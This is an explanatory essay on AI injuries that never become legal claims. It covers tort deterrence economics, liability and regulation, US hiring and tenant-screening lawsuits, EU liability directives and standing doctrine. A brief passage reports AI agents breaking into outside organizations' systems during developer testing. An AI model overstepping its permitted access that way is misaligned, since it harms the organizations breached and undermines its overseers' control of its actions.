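# AI harms that fall on people with no one able to seek a remedy

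## What tort law needs an injured person to do

Tort law deals with civil wrongs, other than breaches of contract, for which an injured person can ask a court for damages (money) or an order, such as one to stop the harmful conduct. Most tort cases arise from car crashes, medical mistakes and faulty products. The same law covers injuries from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, which now steer taxis, flag welfare claims as suspicious and take down people's posts. The injured person need not have used the system or had any say in its software, as when a self-driving taxi hits a pedestrian.

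A tort case begins only when the injured person, or somebody acting for them, brings a claim. No official looks for torts the way police look for crimes. If nobody brings a claim, a company that has wrongfully injured people pays no damages, however clear its fault. Some kinds of AI injury are especially likely to go unclaimed.

Suppose a delivery driver looks down at his phone, runs a red light and breaks a cyclist's leg. She misses three months of work. She sues the delivery firm, which answers for what its drivers do on the job, and a court awards her $40,000 for hospital bills, lost wages and pain. That money does tort law's two main jobs. It compensates the cyclist, and it deters, because the firm now knows what the next broken leg will cost and has a reason to keep phones out of its vans. (Some legal theorists see a deeper purpose, which is to give people recourse against whoever wronged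 them.)

### From injury to remedy

A remedy is whatever puts a harm right or answers for it. The cyclist's remedy was money, but others include a corrected decision, an order to stop or an admission. She had to complete six steps to get hers, and all of them were easy. She noticed the harm, because her leg was broken. She could attribute it to someone, because the van had the firm's name on its side. She had a legal claim, because drivers owe other road users reasonable care. She found a lawyer who would work for a share of the winnings. She could prove her case with a witness and the driver's phone records. And she could collect, because the firm had insurance. If any step had failed, she would probably have got nothing.

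Suppose a landlord turns down a man's application for a flat because a scoring program has confused him with a stranger who has an eviction on record. The man sees only the refusal, and because refusals are common, he has no reason to think he has been injured, let alone by software. If he does find out, he still needs a law that lets him sue for losing the chance to rent the flat, a lawyer willing to take a case worth perhaps a few thousand dollars, and evidence held on another company's servers.

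*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) calls the steps that lead to a dispute naming, blaming and claiming. In naming, a person says to herself that an experience has injured her. In blaming, she attributes the injury to someone's fault and believes that something could be done about it. In claiming, she takes the grievance to whoever she holds responsible and asks for a remedy. A dispute arises only if that party refuses all or part of the claim, and a lawsuit, if there is one, comes after that.

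Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became a recognised disease and a basis for compensation only once the workers stopped regarding bad lungs as part of the job, although the injury, and arguably the fault, had existed all along.

Felstiner and colleagues added that only a small fraction of injurious experiences ever become disputes, and that most drop out early, before any lawyer or court could know about them. Waiving court fees, setting up small claims courts and paying for legal aid help people who have already named an injury and blamed someone for it, so these reforms would not help the man who lost the flat. Felstiner and colleagues concluded that if class and education decide who gets that far, such reforms may widen the gap they are meant to close.

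Later researchers have found the process less orderly than the three-step sequence suggests. Hammerslev, in *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, draws on 572 articles that apply or refer to the framework, and stresses how much the people and institutions around an injured person affect what happens to a problem. These findings do not undermine the point about early losses.

Injuries that people don't recognize are hard to count, because asking workers about their breathing, for example, may change what they notice. Felstiner and colleagues suggested calculating the number from a known rate of harm instead. If a given dose of radiation causes cancer in 30 percent of the people exposed to it, and only 10 percent of an exposed town know that they are ill, then another 20 percent are ill without knowing it, and researchers can work this out without interviewing them. Researchers could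 use a piece of software's error rate in the same way if somebody measured and published it.

### How the threat of a claim is supposed to prevent harm

So far the missing claim looks like a problem for the person who misses out on the money. It is also a problem for everyone the same system might injure next, because of how deterrence works. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey by a Harvard professor of law and economics, gives the standard economic account. Its premises run roughly like this:

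1. Before anyone gets hurt, a company chooses how much to spend on precautions.
2. It chooses the amount that keeps its own total cost lowest, counting both the precautions and what it expects to pay to injured people.
3. Whenever it wrongfully injures someone, it pays for the whole of the harm.
4. Its own costs therefore include the harm it does to others, and the cheapest choice for the company is also the best one for society.

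Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that spending, and *h* the harm if one happens. The social goal is to minimize *x + p(x)h*. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, so its expected cost is exactly that sum and it chooses the right *x*. Under negligence, the more common rule, it pays only if its care fell short of the court's standard. Shavell shows that negligence leads to the same level of care if the court sets the standard correctly, since meeting the standard costs less than paying for the accidents.

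The argument depends mostly on premise 3, which is false whenever injured people fail to claim. Let *q*, the probability of suit, be the share of wrongful injuries that lead to a claim against whoever caused them, and assume for simplicity that every claim succeeds. Under strict liability the company now minimises *x + q·p(x)h*. If *q* is one fifth, it stops spending on care when another dollar would prevent five dollars of harm, because on average it would pay only one of those five in damages.

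Suppose an AI system will injure 100 people, at $100,000 each, unless the company spends $3 million on a precaution that would prevent all the injuries. Because the harm totals $10 million, a court applying the economic standard would call the company negligent for not taking the precaution. If all 100 people sue, the company faces a $10 million bill, so it buys the precaution. If only 20 sue, it faces $2 million and saves $1 million by letting the injuries happen. Skipping the precaution saves the company money whenever fewer than 30 people sue. This can happen without malice or even a deliberate calculation, as long as the company sets its budget by the claims it receives.

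The market can sometimes give a company a reason to be careful even without liability. Shavell points out that when the people at risk are the company's own customers and can see the danger, they will pay less for a dangerous product. Liability matters most when the injured people were never customers, because they can't put this pressure on the company. The rejected tenant, for example, didn't buy the scoring program (the landlord did), and the pedestrian wasn't the taxi company's passenger.

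### Multiplying damages to make up for missing claims

To make up for missing claims, economists propose multiplying damages by 1/*q* when only a fraction *q* of injuries lead to payment. The company then expects to pay *q* × (1/*q*)*h*, which equals *h*, so premise 3 holds again on average. Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue in *Punitive Damages* that, to deter, courts should ordinarily award damages beyond the claimant's own loss if, and only if, the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. In Shavell's example, a firm that dumps toxic waste at night should pay extra, but a firm that causes harm in plain view should not.

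Applied to the 100 injured people, the correction works out as follows.

| People who sue | Total at ordinary damages | Does the $3 million precaution pay? | Multiplier needed | Award to each claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10 million | Yes | 1 | $100,000 |
| 30 | $3 million | Break-even | 3.3 | $333,000 |
| 20 | $2 million | No | 5 | $500,000 |
| 1 | $100,000 | No | 100 | $10 million |
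| 0 | $0 | No | None exists | None |

In the last row, no claim succeeds, so the multiplier would be one divided by zero, which has no value. Multiplying damages deters no one if no court ever awards them, so a multiplier fails completely for the injuries that are best hidden.

It also has problems further up the table. The court has to know *q*, which means knowing how many people the system injured without their noticing, the number that Felstiner and colleagues found so hard to get. When *q* is small, a small error in estimating it changes the award a lot. For example, a court that believes 2 percent of injured people sue, when only 1 percent do, sets the award at half of what it should be. Bigger awards also attract more claimants. If fivefold damages lead 40 people to sue instead of 20, the company pays $20 million for $10 million of harm.

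US law also limits punitive damages. The Supreme Court struck down a punitive award as excessive in *BMW v. Gore* (1996), and it has since indicated that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the ordinary damages. If fewer than one in ten injuries lead to a suit, courts therefore usually cannot raise damages enough to make up fully for the missing suits, although the Court has left room for higher ratios where an injury is hard to detect.

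The multiplier restores deterrence but does not compensate injured people who make no claim. If 20 claimants each receive $500,000, the company pays the right total, but the other 80 injured people get nothing.

### Where regulation does better

The alternative is for the state to set safety rules in advance. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, named four factors that determine which approach is better: who knows more about the risk, whether wrongdoers could pay for the harm they do, whether they would be sued at all, and what each system costs to run. Knowledge and running costs tend to favor liability, because companies usually know their own products better than officials do, and courts spend money only after something has gone wrong, whereas inspectors cost money every year. The chance that wrongdoers could not pay or would not be sued tends to favor regulation.

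Sometimes, though, the state knows more about the harm than the people injured. Shavell mentions people breathing in a carcinogen that they can neither see nor smell. They will not sue, and an official with instruments is better placed to act. A flawed scoring program is much like that carcinogen, because the people it harms may not be able to detect it.

Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, modeled liability and regulation together. In the model, regulators know too little about the risk, and wrongdoers sometimes escape suit or cannot pay, so neither tool alone reduces risk as far as it should. Using both is generally better than using either alone.

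### The American preference for liability in 2026

US officials have recently voiced stronger support for lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee on 15 September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety was to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Days later he told CNBC that the government would not become a "liability shield" for the labs, and that they could slow down whenever they wanted (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). David Sacks, until recently the White House's lead adviser on AI, also wanted product liability to discipline the industry and opposed an approval regime (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

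By October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described liability as a cornerstone of the administration's approach to AI safety. That month, a White House task force also told developers to disclose incidents. Bessent and Sacks were arguing that *existing* liability law would work better than new rules, a narrower position than support for liability in general.

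Lawyers already see gaps in existing law. Eastland noted that courts have few precedents on how careful an AI company must be, or on how to split responsibility between the developer, which builds a system, and the deployer, which uses it on or for other people. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to show when an AI agent acted on its own. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an AI agent could do something that would be criminal if a person did it, and existing law might hold nobody responsible.

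Weil makes probably the best case for liability in *Your AI Breaks It?*. He argues that regulators can't write rules that would make advanced AI safe, because nobody yet has a reliable method for doing so. Developers know the most about their own systems, and he argues that if they have to pay for whatever harm they cause, they will use that knowledge to prevent it, including by holding a model back when the best available safeguards are not good enough.

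Weil thinks negligence law won't do this. After a road accident, a court considers whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or the car needed to be that big. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests could escape liability even if its engineers knew the tests were inadequate. Weil therefore wants courts to impose strict liability for harm done by frontier AI, as they would for dynamite or a pet tiger. Theory supports him. Shavell shows that under negligence even careful companies do too much of a risky activity, because they don't pay for the accidents that still happen. So the strongest argument for liability is an argument for changing the law that Bessent and Sacks want to rely on. Stanciuc reports that Representative Lori Trahan's draft bill would partly make this change by holding developers responsible for harm even when they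 took reasonable care.

Lior (2024), who teaches law at Drexel University, is more confident in the law as it stands. *Holding AI Accountable* argues that tort doctrines have adapted to every new technology since the Industrial Revolution and will adapt to AI. One such doctrine is market share liability, which lets a court make each manufacturer pay in proportion to its share of the market when an injured person cannot tell whose product hurt her. Courts have been reluctant to apply it beyond cases about the drug DES, which manufacturers sold in identical form and which did harm that appeared only years later. Even if courts applied it more widely, it would help someone who knows that an AI system injured her and can't say whose, but it would not help someone who has no idea that AI was involved.

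Weil acknowledges that a company that killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had paid for the harm, and that nobody would sue over human extinction. He proposes to charge companies for such risks earlier, through punitive damages in "near miss" cases, where a small harm shows that a far larger one was possible. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, damages can cover a harm 1,000 times as large as the largest insurable one; if there are ten, they can cover a harm only ten times as large. This applies the multiplier across events instead of people, and it has the same weakness, since a near miss counts only if somebody sues over it. Weil also accepts that no one would be entitled to bring a tort suit over some harms, such as AI interference in an election.

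Critics of relying on liability tend to start with how slow lawsuits are. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) finds tort law inadequate for governing the transition to advanced AI, though he does not dismiss it. He describes software that anyone can copy without limit, and capabilities that become about ten times cheaper within a year. A lawsuit can take more than a year to reach trial. Ball proposes that private bodies, which the government would license and oversee, certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Certification would protect developers from tort claims over what users do with their models.

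Under that bargain, injured people would lose some of their claims. Someone who loses her savings to a fraudster using a certified model could no longer sue the developer. She could sue only the fraudster, and she would get her savings back only if she could find him and he still had the money. Ball would leave consumer protection and civil rights law alone and keep self-driving cars out of the scheme, which limits the loss. Still, the proposal responds to the weakness of tort claims partly by barring some of them, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how many injuries the certifiers would prevent.

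In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI industry, argues that companies should be liable for the damage they do, but that this is no reason to oppose regulation. He seems to be right on the economics. Shavell's work of the 1980s treats lawsuits and safety rules as complements, because each covers cases that the other misses. An administration that leaves safety to lawsuits is assuming that injured people are very likely to sue. Stricter liability makes suits more likely by sparing the injured person from having to prove carelessness, but she still has to know that she was harmed and what caused it.

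### Why a claim may be missing

The six steps can fail in many places, but there are three kinds of failure, and each needs a different fix. Telling the rejected tenant that software made the decision doesn't help him if the law gives him no claim, and giving him a claim doesn't help if he would have to spend $50,000 to recover $5,000.

Some people harmed by an AI system do not know that it harmed them. They may not notice the injury, or may put it down to bad luck. Others know what happened but lack the records to prove it.

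Other injured people have no right to sue. The law may not recognise their kind of loss, or may protect the company or government agency that caused it. Sometimes a statute makes the conduct illegal but lets only officials enforce it.

The rest know they were harmed, can prove it and have a right to sue, but lack the means. The case may cost more than it would bring in, or the injured person may be a child or too ill to sue, with nobody to do it for them. The wrongdoer may also have too little money or insurance to pay a judgment. Lawyers call such a person judgment-proof. They are seldom worth suing, and lawyers paid a share of the winnings will turn the case away.

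## Injured people who do not know or cannot prove that AI was the cause

A woman whose job application is rejected may not know that anyone wronged her. She may suspect unfairness but not know that software screened her, or she may know about the software but not which company made it. Or she may know all of this but lack the records to prove it. A law that helps with one of these problems often does nothing about the others. Two American lawsuits, one over jobs and one over apartments, went differently largely because the applicants started out knowing different things.

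### A hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has a finance degree and suffers from anxiety and depression. He says that from 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that take applications through Workday, a personnel software company, and that every employer turned him down. In February 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability.

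An applicant can learn almost nothing from one rejection. If a qualified person has a 10 percent chance of an interview each time, the chance of getting none from three applications is 73 percent, so three failures look like ordinary luck. The chance of getting none from 100 is about 1 in 38,000. Someone who gives up after a dozen tries probably has too few rejections to see a pattern. Even 100 rejections in a row suggest only that they have a common cause, which could be biased software or a badly written résumé.

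Mobley inferred that software was involved partly because he applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), accepted that rejections in the middle of the night made automation plausible, which was enough at that early stage. An article in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), suggested that the employer may instead have set a simple "knockout" rule, such as rejecting anyone without a required license. In that case, a computer would still have rejected him, but Workday's AI would not have been involved.

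He also had trouble saying whose conduct was at fault. The court dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 and, according to the law firm Proskauer (2024), found it unclear "what or whose specific use of the tools" was supposed to be discriminatory. An outsider can't easily tell, because Workday supplies the platform but each employer decides whether to switch on the AI features and how to set them up.

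In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of an amended complaint proceed. She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, in which a practice harms one group more than others regardless of intent. She also held that a software vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer has delegated the job of rejecting applicants to it. She reasoned that otherwise a vendor could secretly build a tool that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges, and apparently no one would be liable for intentional discrimination, because the employers wouldn't have known.

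In May 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Judge Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, a group lawsuit that covers only people who sign up for it. But applicants could not tell whether AI had screened them, and so whether they could sign up. Under the court's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025), applicants listed the employers they had applied to through Workday since September 2020. An outside administrator checked those employers against Workday's list of customers that had used the AI features, and told each applicant whether she could join. The lawyers would then ask the employers whether the software had recommended her.

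To start, an applicant needed to know only that she had been over forty and had used Workday's site. But the employers would learn her name, which may have discouraged people who still hoped to work for them.

More than 15,000 people joined the case against Workday. On November 10, 2026, the company asked Judge Lin to break up the group and to refuse a separate request for class actions over race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues there is "no evidence" that its AI scored or screened the overwhelming majority of those who joined. Workday also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

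That comparison suggests that applicants can learn little from the outcome alone. It doesn't rule out harm from the software, because most applicants everywhere are rejected or hear nothing, and the rates could still differ. By Workday's figures, fewer than one in five of these employers had enabled the features at issue.

Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained contained no ages, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. If that's right, the plaintiffs still lack basic data for an age claim nearly four years after Mobley sued. The court has not ruled on these arguments, and the hearing is set for March 9, 2027.

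The collective action against Workday leaves out everyone who never signed up, including people who don't know they have a claim. A class action for damages can cover even applicants who have never heard of the case, because it ordinarily includes everyone who fits its description unless they opt out. Workday itself says the proposed classes would include millions of people.

### A tenant who knew there was a score

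Mary Louis had a better start because an email told her that a third-party service had turned down her application for an apartment in Massachusetts. She had applied with a housing voucher, a public subsidy that pays part of the rent. US law treats tenant-screening reports much like credit reports, so a landlord who rejects an applicant because of one has to tell the applicant and name the company that supplied it. In her case the company was SafeRent, which scores applicants for landlords.

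It is less clear whether job applicants have the same right when an AI system scores them. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a California case filed in January 2026, may help settle this. The applicants allege under consumer-reporting law that Eightfold's tools profiled and scored them without adequate disclosure (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*).

SafeRent's defense was similar to Workday's. It argued that it only supplied a score and that landlords made the final decision. Fortune (2024) reported that the US Justice Department backed the tenants on this point and that the judge refused to dismiss the case on those grounds.

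Louis also had a simpler claim to prove than the Workday plaintiffs. Her lawyers at Cohen Milstein argued that the score's design ignored vouchers, even though public housing authorities pay, on average, more than 73 percent of a voucher holder's rent directly to the landlord. Landlords could not adjust the score to allow for this. If the lawyers are right, the same flaw affected every voucher holder, and nobody had to reconstruct how Louis's own file was handled. The Workday plaintiffs are challenging three features, built by two companies, that each employer configures for itself.

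The court approved a $2.275 million settlement on November 20, 2024. The *SafeRent Final Approval Order* (2024) covers, among others, Black and Hispanic voucher users in Massachusetts who lost housing because of their scores, whether or not they had thought of suing. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords scores, or recommendations based on them, for voucher holders. Landlords must certify that an applicant has no voucher before getting a score, according to Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent's $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024). Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the score was discriminatory.

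### Which harms reach a federal judge

Lawsuits like these seem to be rare compared with reports of AI discrimination. *Visible to the Court* (Yu, Hutson and two co-authors, 2026) compared what US federal judges write about AI with the AI problems that become public. The researchers searched a government archive for opinions (judges' written explanations of their rulings) that mentioned "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning" in the first ten pages, and found 727, dated 2006 to 2026. One author read them all and removed 168 in which AI was not central, leaving 559.

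The team developed its categories on small batches, had GPT-5 label the rest, and checked 50 of the labels by hand, finding close agreement. They then compared the results with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures and harms that held nearly 1,000 classified incidents when they copied it in March 2026.

| Type of incident | Share of incidents | Nearest type of court opinion | Share of opinions |
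|---|---|---|---|
| System failures and limitations | 26.42% | No clear counterpart | None |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 19.53% | Split among several | Not comparable |
| Discrimination and unequal performance | 14.88% | Justice and equity | 4.69% |
| Disinformation and surveillance | 8.50% | No clear counterpart | None |
| Privacy and security | 7.69% | Data protection | 9.17% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 0.20% | Intellectual property | 28.79% |

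Discrimination's share of the incidents is about three times its share of the opinions, where it accounts for 22 cases, including *Mobley*. Yu and Hutson offer several reasons. Some discrimination claims require proof of intent, which is very hard to get from an opaque system, and the harms vary so much from person to person that courts may not let people sue as a class.

People tend to sue over what they can prove without explaining how a model works. Of the court opinions in cases brought by individuals, 45 percent involved consumer protection claims and 28 percent involved data protection claims. A plaintiff can prove a false advertisement or an unauthorized face scan without examining the software, but proving that a ranking was biased is much harder.

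The comparison is rough, though. The 4.69 percent figure is a share of 469 opinions, while elsewhere the paper divides by all 559 and gets 3.94 percent. The totals seem to differ because they include different numbers of opinions about AI in the legal process itself, such as lawyers filing briefs that a chatbot wrote, which have nothing to do with injuries from AI. Without any of those, 342 opinions remain and discrimination makes up 6.4 percent, which is still less than half its share of incidents.

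The study matched no kind of court opinion to system failures, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. Courts sort cases by legal claim, so a failure that hurts somebody may be treated as negligence and counted among the 38 opinions that the study labels "harmful conduct". Other failures may have injured no one. A single coder also decided which incident categories matched which kinds of opinion.

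The sample is also incomplete. The two search terms miss opinions that refer only to an "algorithm" or an "automated decision system". The sample does not cover state courts, which hear most American tort cases. The study also counts opinions rather than filings, so a lawsuit that settles early may not appear at all, while a long one can produce several opinions. The incident database, by contrast, covers the whole world and relies heavily on news reports.

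Neither collection includes injuries that nobody noticed. The study is decent evidence that the discrimination people notice seldom leads to a federal opinion, but it can't be used to estimate how likely an injured person is to sue.

### Telling people that software was involved

One way to address hidden software is to require companies to disclose it. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to warn candidates before using an automated hiring tool and to commission a bias audit every year. According to Mills, the state comptroller found in December 2025 that the city's enforcement had been ineffective, with misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of the audits.

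Connecticut will require fuller notices from October 2027, including the tool's purpose, its trade name and the kinds of data it uses. The trade name could matter a lot because it tells an applicant whose software screened her. Since October 2026, employers there have also been unable to defend against a discrimination claim by pointing out that they used an automated tool.

An applicant needs an explanation after the decision to learn that the tool misjudged her, because a notice sent beforehand can't show this. EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company had refused a customer a contract worth about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to know, in understandable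 terms, which personal data the check had used and how, and that a formula alone was not enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

How much an explanation helps depends on what's in it. An explanation that cited Mobley's 1995 graduation date would have strongly suggested age bias, but he would have learned nothing from "low match with the role." Even a full account of one decision doesn't show how the system treats other people, which is what a disparate impact claim is about.

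Companies can also argue that a human made the final decision, as SafeRent did. The EU's Court of Justice partly limited this argument in 2023, when it held that a credit score counts as the decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, even if a human makes the final decision. In both cases the applicant has to ask, so she needs some reason to wonder whether AI was involved.

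### Making companies hand over the evidence

Courts can order a company to produce its records. The staged process in *Mobley* did this, and the plaintiffs could hardly have learned otherwise which employers used the AI features. But a disclosure order helps only someone who already suspects enough to sue. Mobley reached that point after a hundred rejections and a reply that arrived before two in the morning. An applicant with three refusals and no reason to suspect AI will not seek an order.

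The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed from December 9, 2026, includes disclosure rules. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers strictly liable for defects.

Suppose an AI-controlled insulin pump gives a man a dangerous overdose. If he presents enough facts to make his claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the pump was defective. The court also presumes a defect if he shows that the pump broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or that it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the overdose if such defects typically cause that kind of harm.

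If a patient has the records but technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, he has to show only that a defect, or its link to his injury, is likely, and the court will then presume it. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. If the patient cannot identify a manufacturer or another responsible company in the EU, he can ask the seller to name one or to name its own supplier. A seller that fails to do so within a month can be liable itself.

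The directive greatly helps someone who knows that a machine injured them, but it offers almost nothing to a rejected job applicant or tenant. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for property and data used only for work. Purely financial loss, discrimination and invasion of privacy do not trigger liability under it, although national law may still offer a claim. Lost wages are therefore covered when they result from an injury such as a broken leg, but not when they result from a biased ranking.

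People who learn of an injury late get some protection, because the three-year limit for suing starts only when they know, or should know, about the harm, the defect and who is responsible. But the right to sue normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for personal injuries that are slow to appear.

### The directive that the EU dropped

The AI Liability Directive, a companion law that the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have covered some of the excluded cases. The Commission gave biased recruitment as an example of where it would help. The directive concerned fault-based claims under national law, so it could have applied to any kind of loss that national law already compensated.

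Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system if a person plausibly suspected that it had harmed her. If a company had breached a relevant duty, a court could also have presumed that the breach led to the system's output. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused her loss. A rejected job applicant, for example, would have had to show that she lost the job because of the system's ranking, and the employer could have answered that its recruiters had ignored the ranking.

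The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Calls to bring it back grew in 2026, after AI agents got into outside organizations' systems during testing by OpenAI and Anthropic. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), published as *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, named Brando Benifei, Kim van Sparrentak and Axel Voss among the members of the European Parliament who think these incidents exposed gaps in the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has said that the AI Act is enough to handle the risks from autonomous agents. The act lets regulators fine companies, but it doesn't give injured people a claim for damages.

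When an AI agent breaks into an organization's systems, the organization has a decent chance of finding out and may have security staff who can trace the source. Lawmakers who write a new directive with that case in mind could easily end up helping injured people prove who was responsible while doing little for those who never learn they were injured.

A person can't discover some of these injuries alone, even with a good lawyer, because doing so requires comparing how a system treats large numbers of people. Reports to authorities might help, as might New York's bias audits, which compare how often a tool selects people of different races and sexes. The audits don't have to cover age or disability, so they could miss the age bias that 15,000 people allege against Workday. Even an audit that found a gap between older and younger applicants would not show which older applicants should have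 been interviewed.

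## Injuries for which the law gives nobody a claim

A person can know that software injured her, have the records to prove it and still have no claim. She may lack *standing*, the right to bring a particular matter before a court, which usually requires that she was harmed herself. She may lack a *cause of action*, a legal rule that entitles someone in her position to sue over this kind of wrong. A cause of action that comes from a statute is called a private right of action. Or the defendant may have *immunity*, which protects it from being sued, or from paying damages, even if she has standing and a cause of action.

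Legislators can fix some of these problems by passing a statute that creates a cause of action or waives their own government's immunity. They can't create standing in the US federal courts that way, because judges derive the standing requirement from the Constitution.

Damon Landor, a Rastafarian whose faith forbids cutting his hair, had three weeks left to serve when he was moved to a new Louisiana prison. As WNYC's *Supreme Court rules that prison guards can't be sued* recounts, he carried a court decision requiring the state's prisons to respect his practice. A guard threw it in the trash, and two others handcuffed him to a chair and shaved his head.

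Landor had standing. But the state was immune from damages, as the law professor Samuel Bagenstos explained to Michigan Law, so Landor could seek money only by suing the officials personally. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that he had no claim against them either. Congress had imposed the religious-freedom rule as a condition of federal funding, and Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned, in a passage the ABA Journal quotes, that the officials had never agreed to answer such suits. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that prisoners like Landor "will often be left remediless."

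Government immunity grew out of the old rule that nobody could sue the king in his own courts. Most governments have given up part of it. Since 1946, the US federal government has accepted many suits over its employees' negligence, but not over decisions that involve policy judgment. An agency's decision to buy a flawed scoring program might count as policy judgment, while a clerk's typing error probably would not. Officials sued personally have a separate immunity, which generally protects them unless they violated a clearly established right. Courts can often still order officials to obey the law in future, but such an order would not have helped Landor, who had already left prison.

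Excluding opinions about AI in legal proceedings, government bodies were defendants in about 7 percent of the court opinions on AI that Yu and Hutson studied, and companies in 77 percent. Government immunity may partly explain the difference, but so may the fact that companies build and sell most AI systems.

### A false alert in a credit file

The leading American case on standing and false data is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit reporting company, sold an add-on that compared only consumers' first and last names with a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. In 2011 a California car dealer ran a credit check on Sergio Ramirez and refused to sell him a car, saying he was on a "terrorist list." The software was much simpler than modern AI, but a more sophisticated system that falsely labels someone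 raises the same legal problem.

Ramirez sued for himself and 8,184 others who had asked TransUnion for their files, which carried the same kind of alert. They had a cause of action because the Fair Credit Reporting Act lets consumers sue over willful violations and recover $100 to $1,000 each without proving a loss, plus punitive damages. A jury awarded more than $60 million, which an appeals court cut to about $40 million. But the two sides had agreed before trial that TransUnion had sent businesses the reports of only 1,853 class members during the seven months the class definition covered. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that only those 1,853 could claim damages for the false alerts.

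Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that a plaintiff in federal court must show a concrete injury that the defendant probably caused and a court could probably remedy. Physical and financial harms qualify, as does an intangible harm that closely resembles one American courts have traditionally recognized. Sending a business a report that links someone to terrorism resembles defamation, so the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses had standing. TransUnion objected that it had labeled them only a "potential match," which was literally true. The majority found a misleading label close enough to a false one, which should help people whom software labels "high risk" or "likely fraud."

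Kavanaugh compared the other 6,332 files to an insulting letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer. The plaintiffs argued that TransUnion might send the alerts later. Kavanaugh responded with the example of a woman driving home ahead of a reckless driver who never hits her. She was at risk, but she has no injury to claim damages for. A court can order a defendant to prevent harm when the risk is imminent and substantial, but it generally cannot award damages until the harm happens.

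He also pointed out that, as far as the evidence showed, the 6,332 didn't know about the alerts, and many would first learn of their "injury" when a check arrived. That is a good reason to doubt that they suffered distress, but not to doubt that anyone lost a loan, since a person can lose a loan without learning why.

Justice Elena Kagan asked in dissent why it was speculative that a company in the business of selling credit reports would sell one. The figures offer some support for her point. TransUnion sent out about 23 percent of these people's reports in seven months, and the law let them claim for a period of 46 months. If the chance had been the same for everyone in every seven-month stretch, TransUnion would have sent out about 80 percent of the reports at some point over the 46 months. That estimate is probably too high, because people often ask for their files when they are about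 to borrow, so those seven months may have been unusually busy. Kavanaugh called a similar argument serious but said the plaintiffs had to prove which reports had gone out, and that their lawyers could have contacted those people.

In the main dissent (available on FindLaw), Justice Clarence Thomas distinguished duties owed to a particular person from duties owed to the whole community. He argued that in early American law, breaking a duty owed to a person was enough to let that person sue. For instance, the first Congress let copyright holders collect fixed damages without showing that they had lost money. Thomas concluded that all 8,185 consumers could sue because TransUnion owed each of them a duty to take reasonable care that their own file was accurate.

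Suppose a tenant-screening company's software wrongly scores a woman as likely to skip the rent. If no landlord has asked for the score, the majority would deny her damages. Thomas would let her sue at once if a statute gave her a right to an accurate file. Kagan would probably agree with him in practice, because screening companies exist to sell scores. Without such a statute, she has no obvious claim under any of these views, because defamation requires the company to share the score with someone else.

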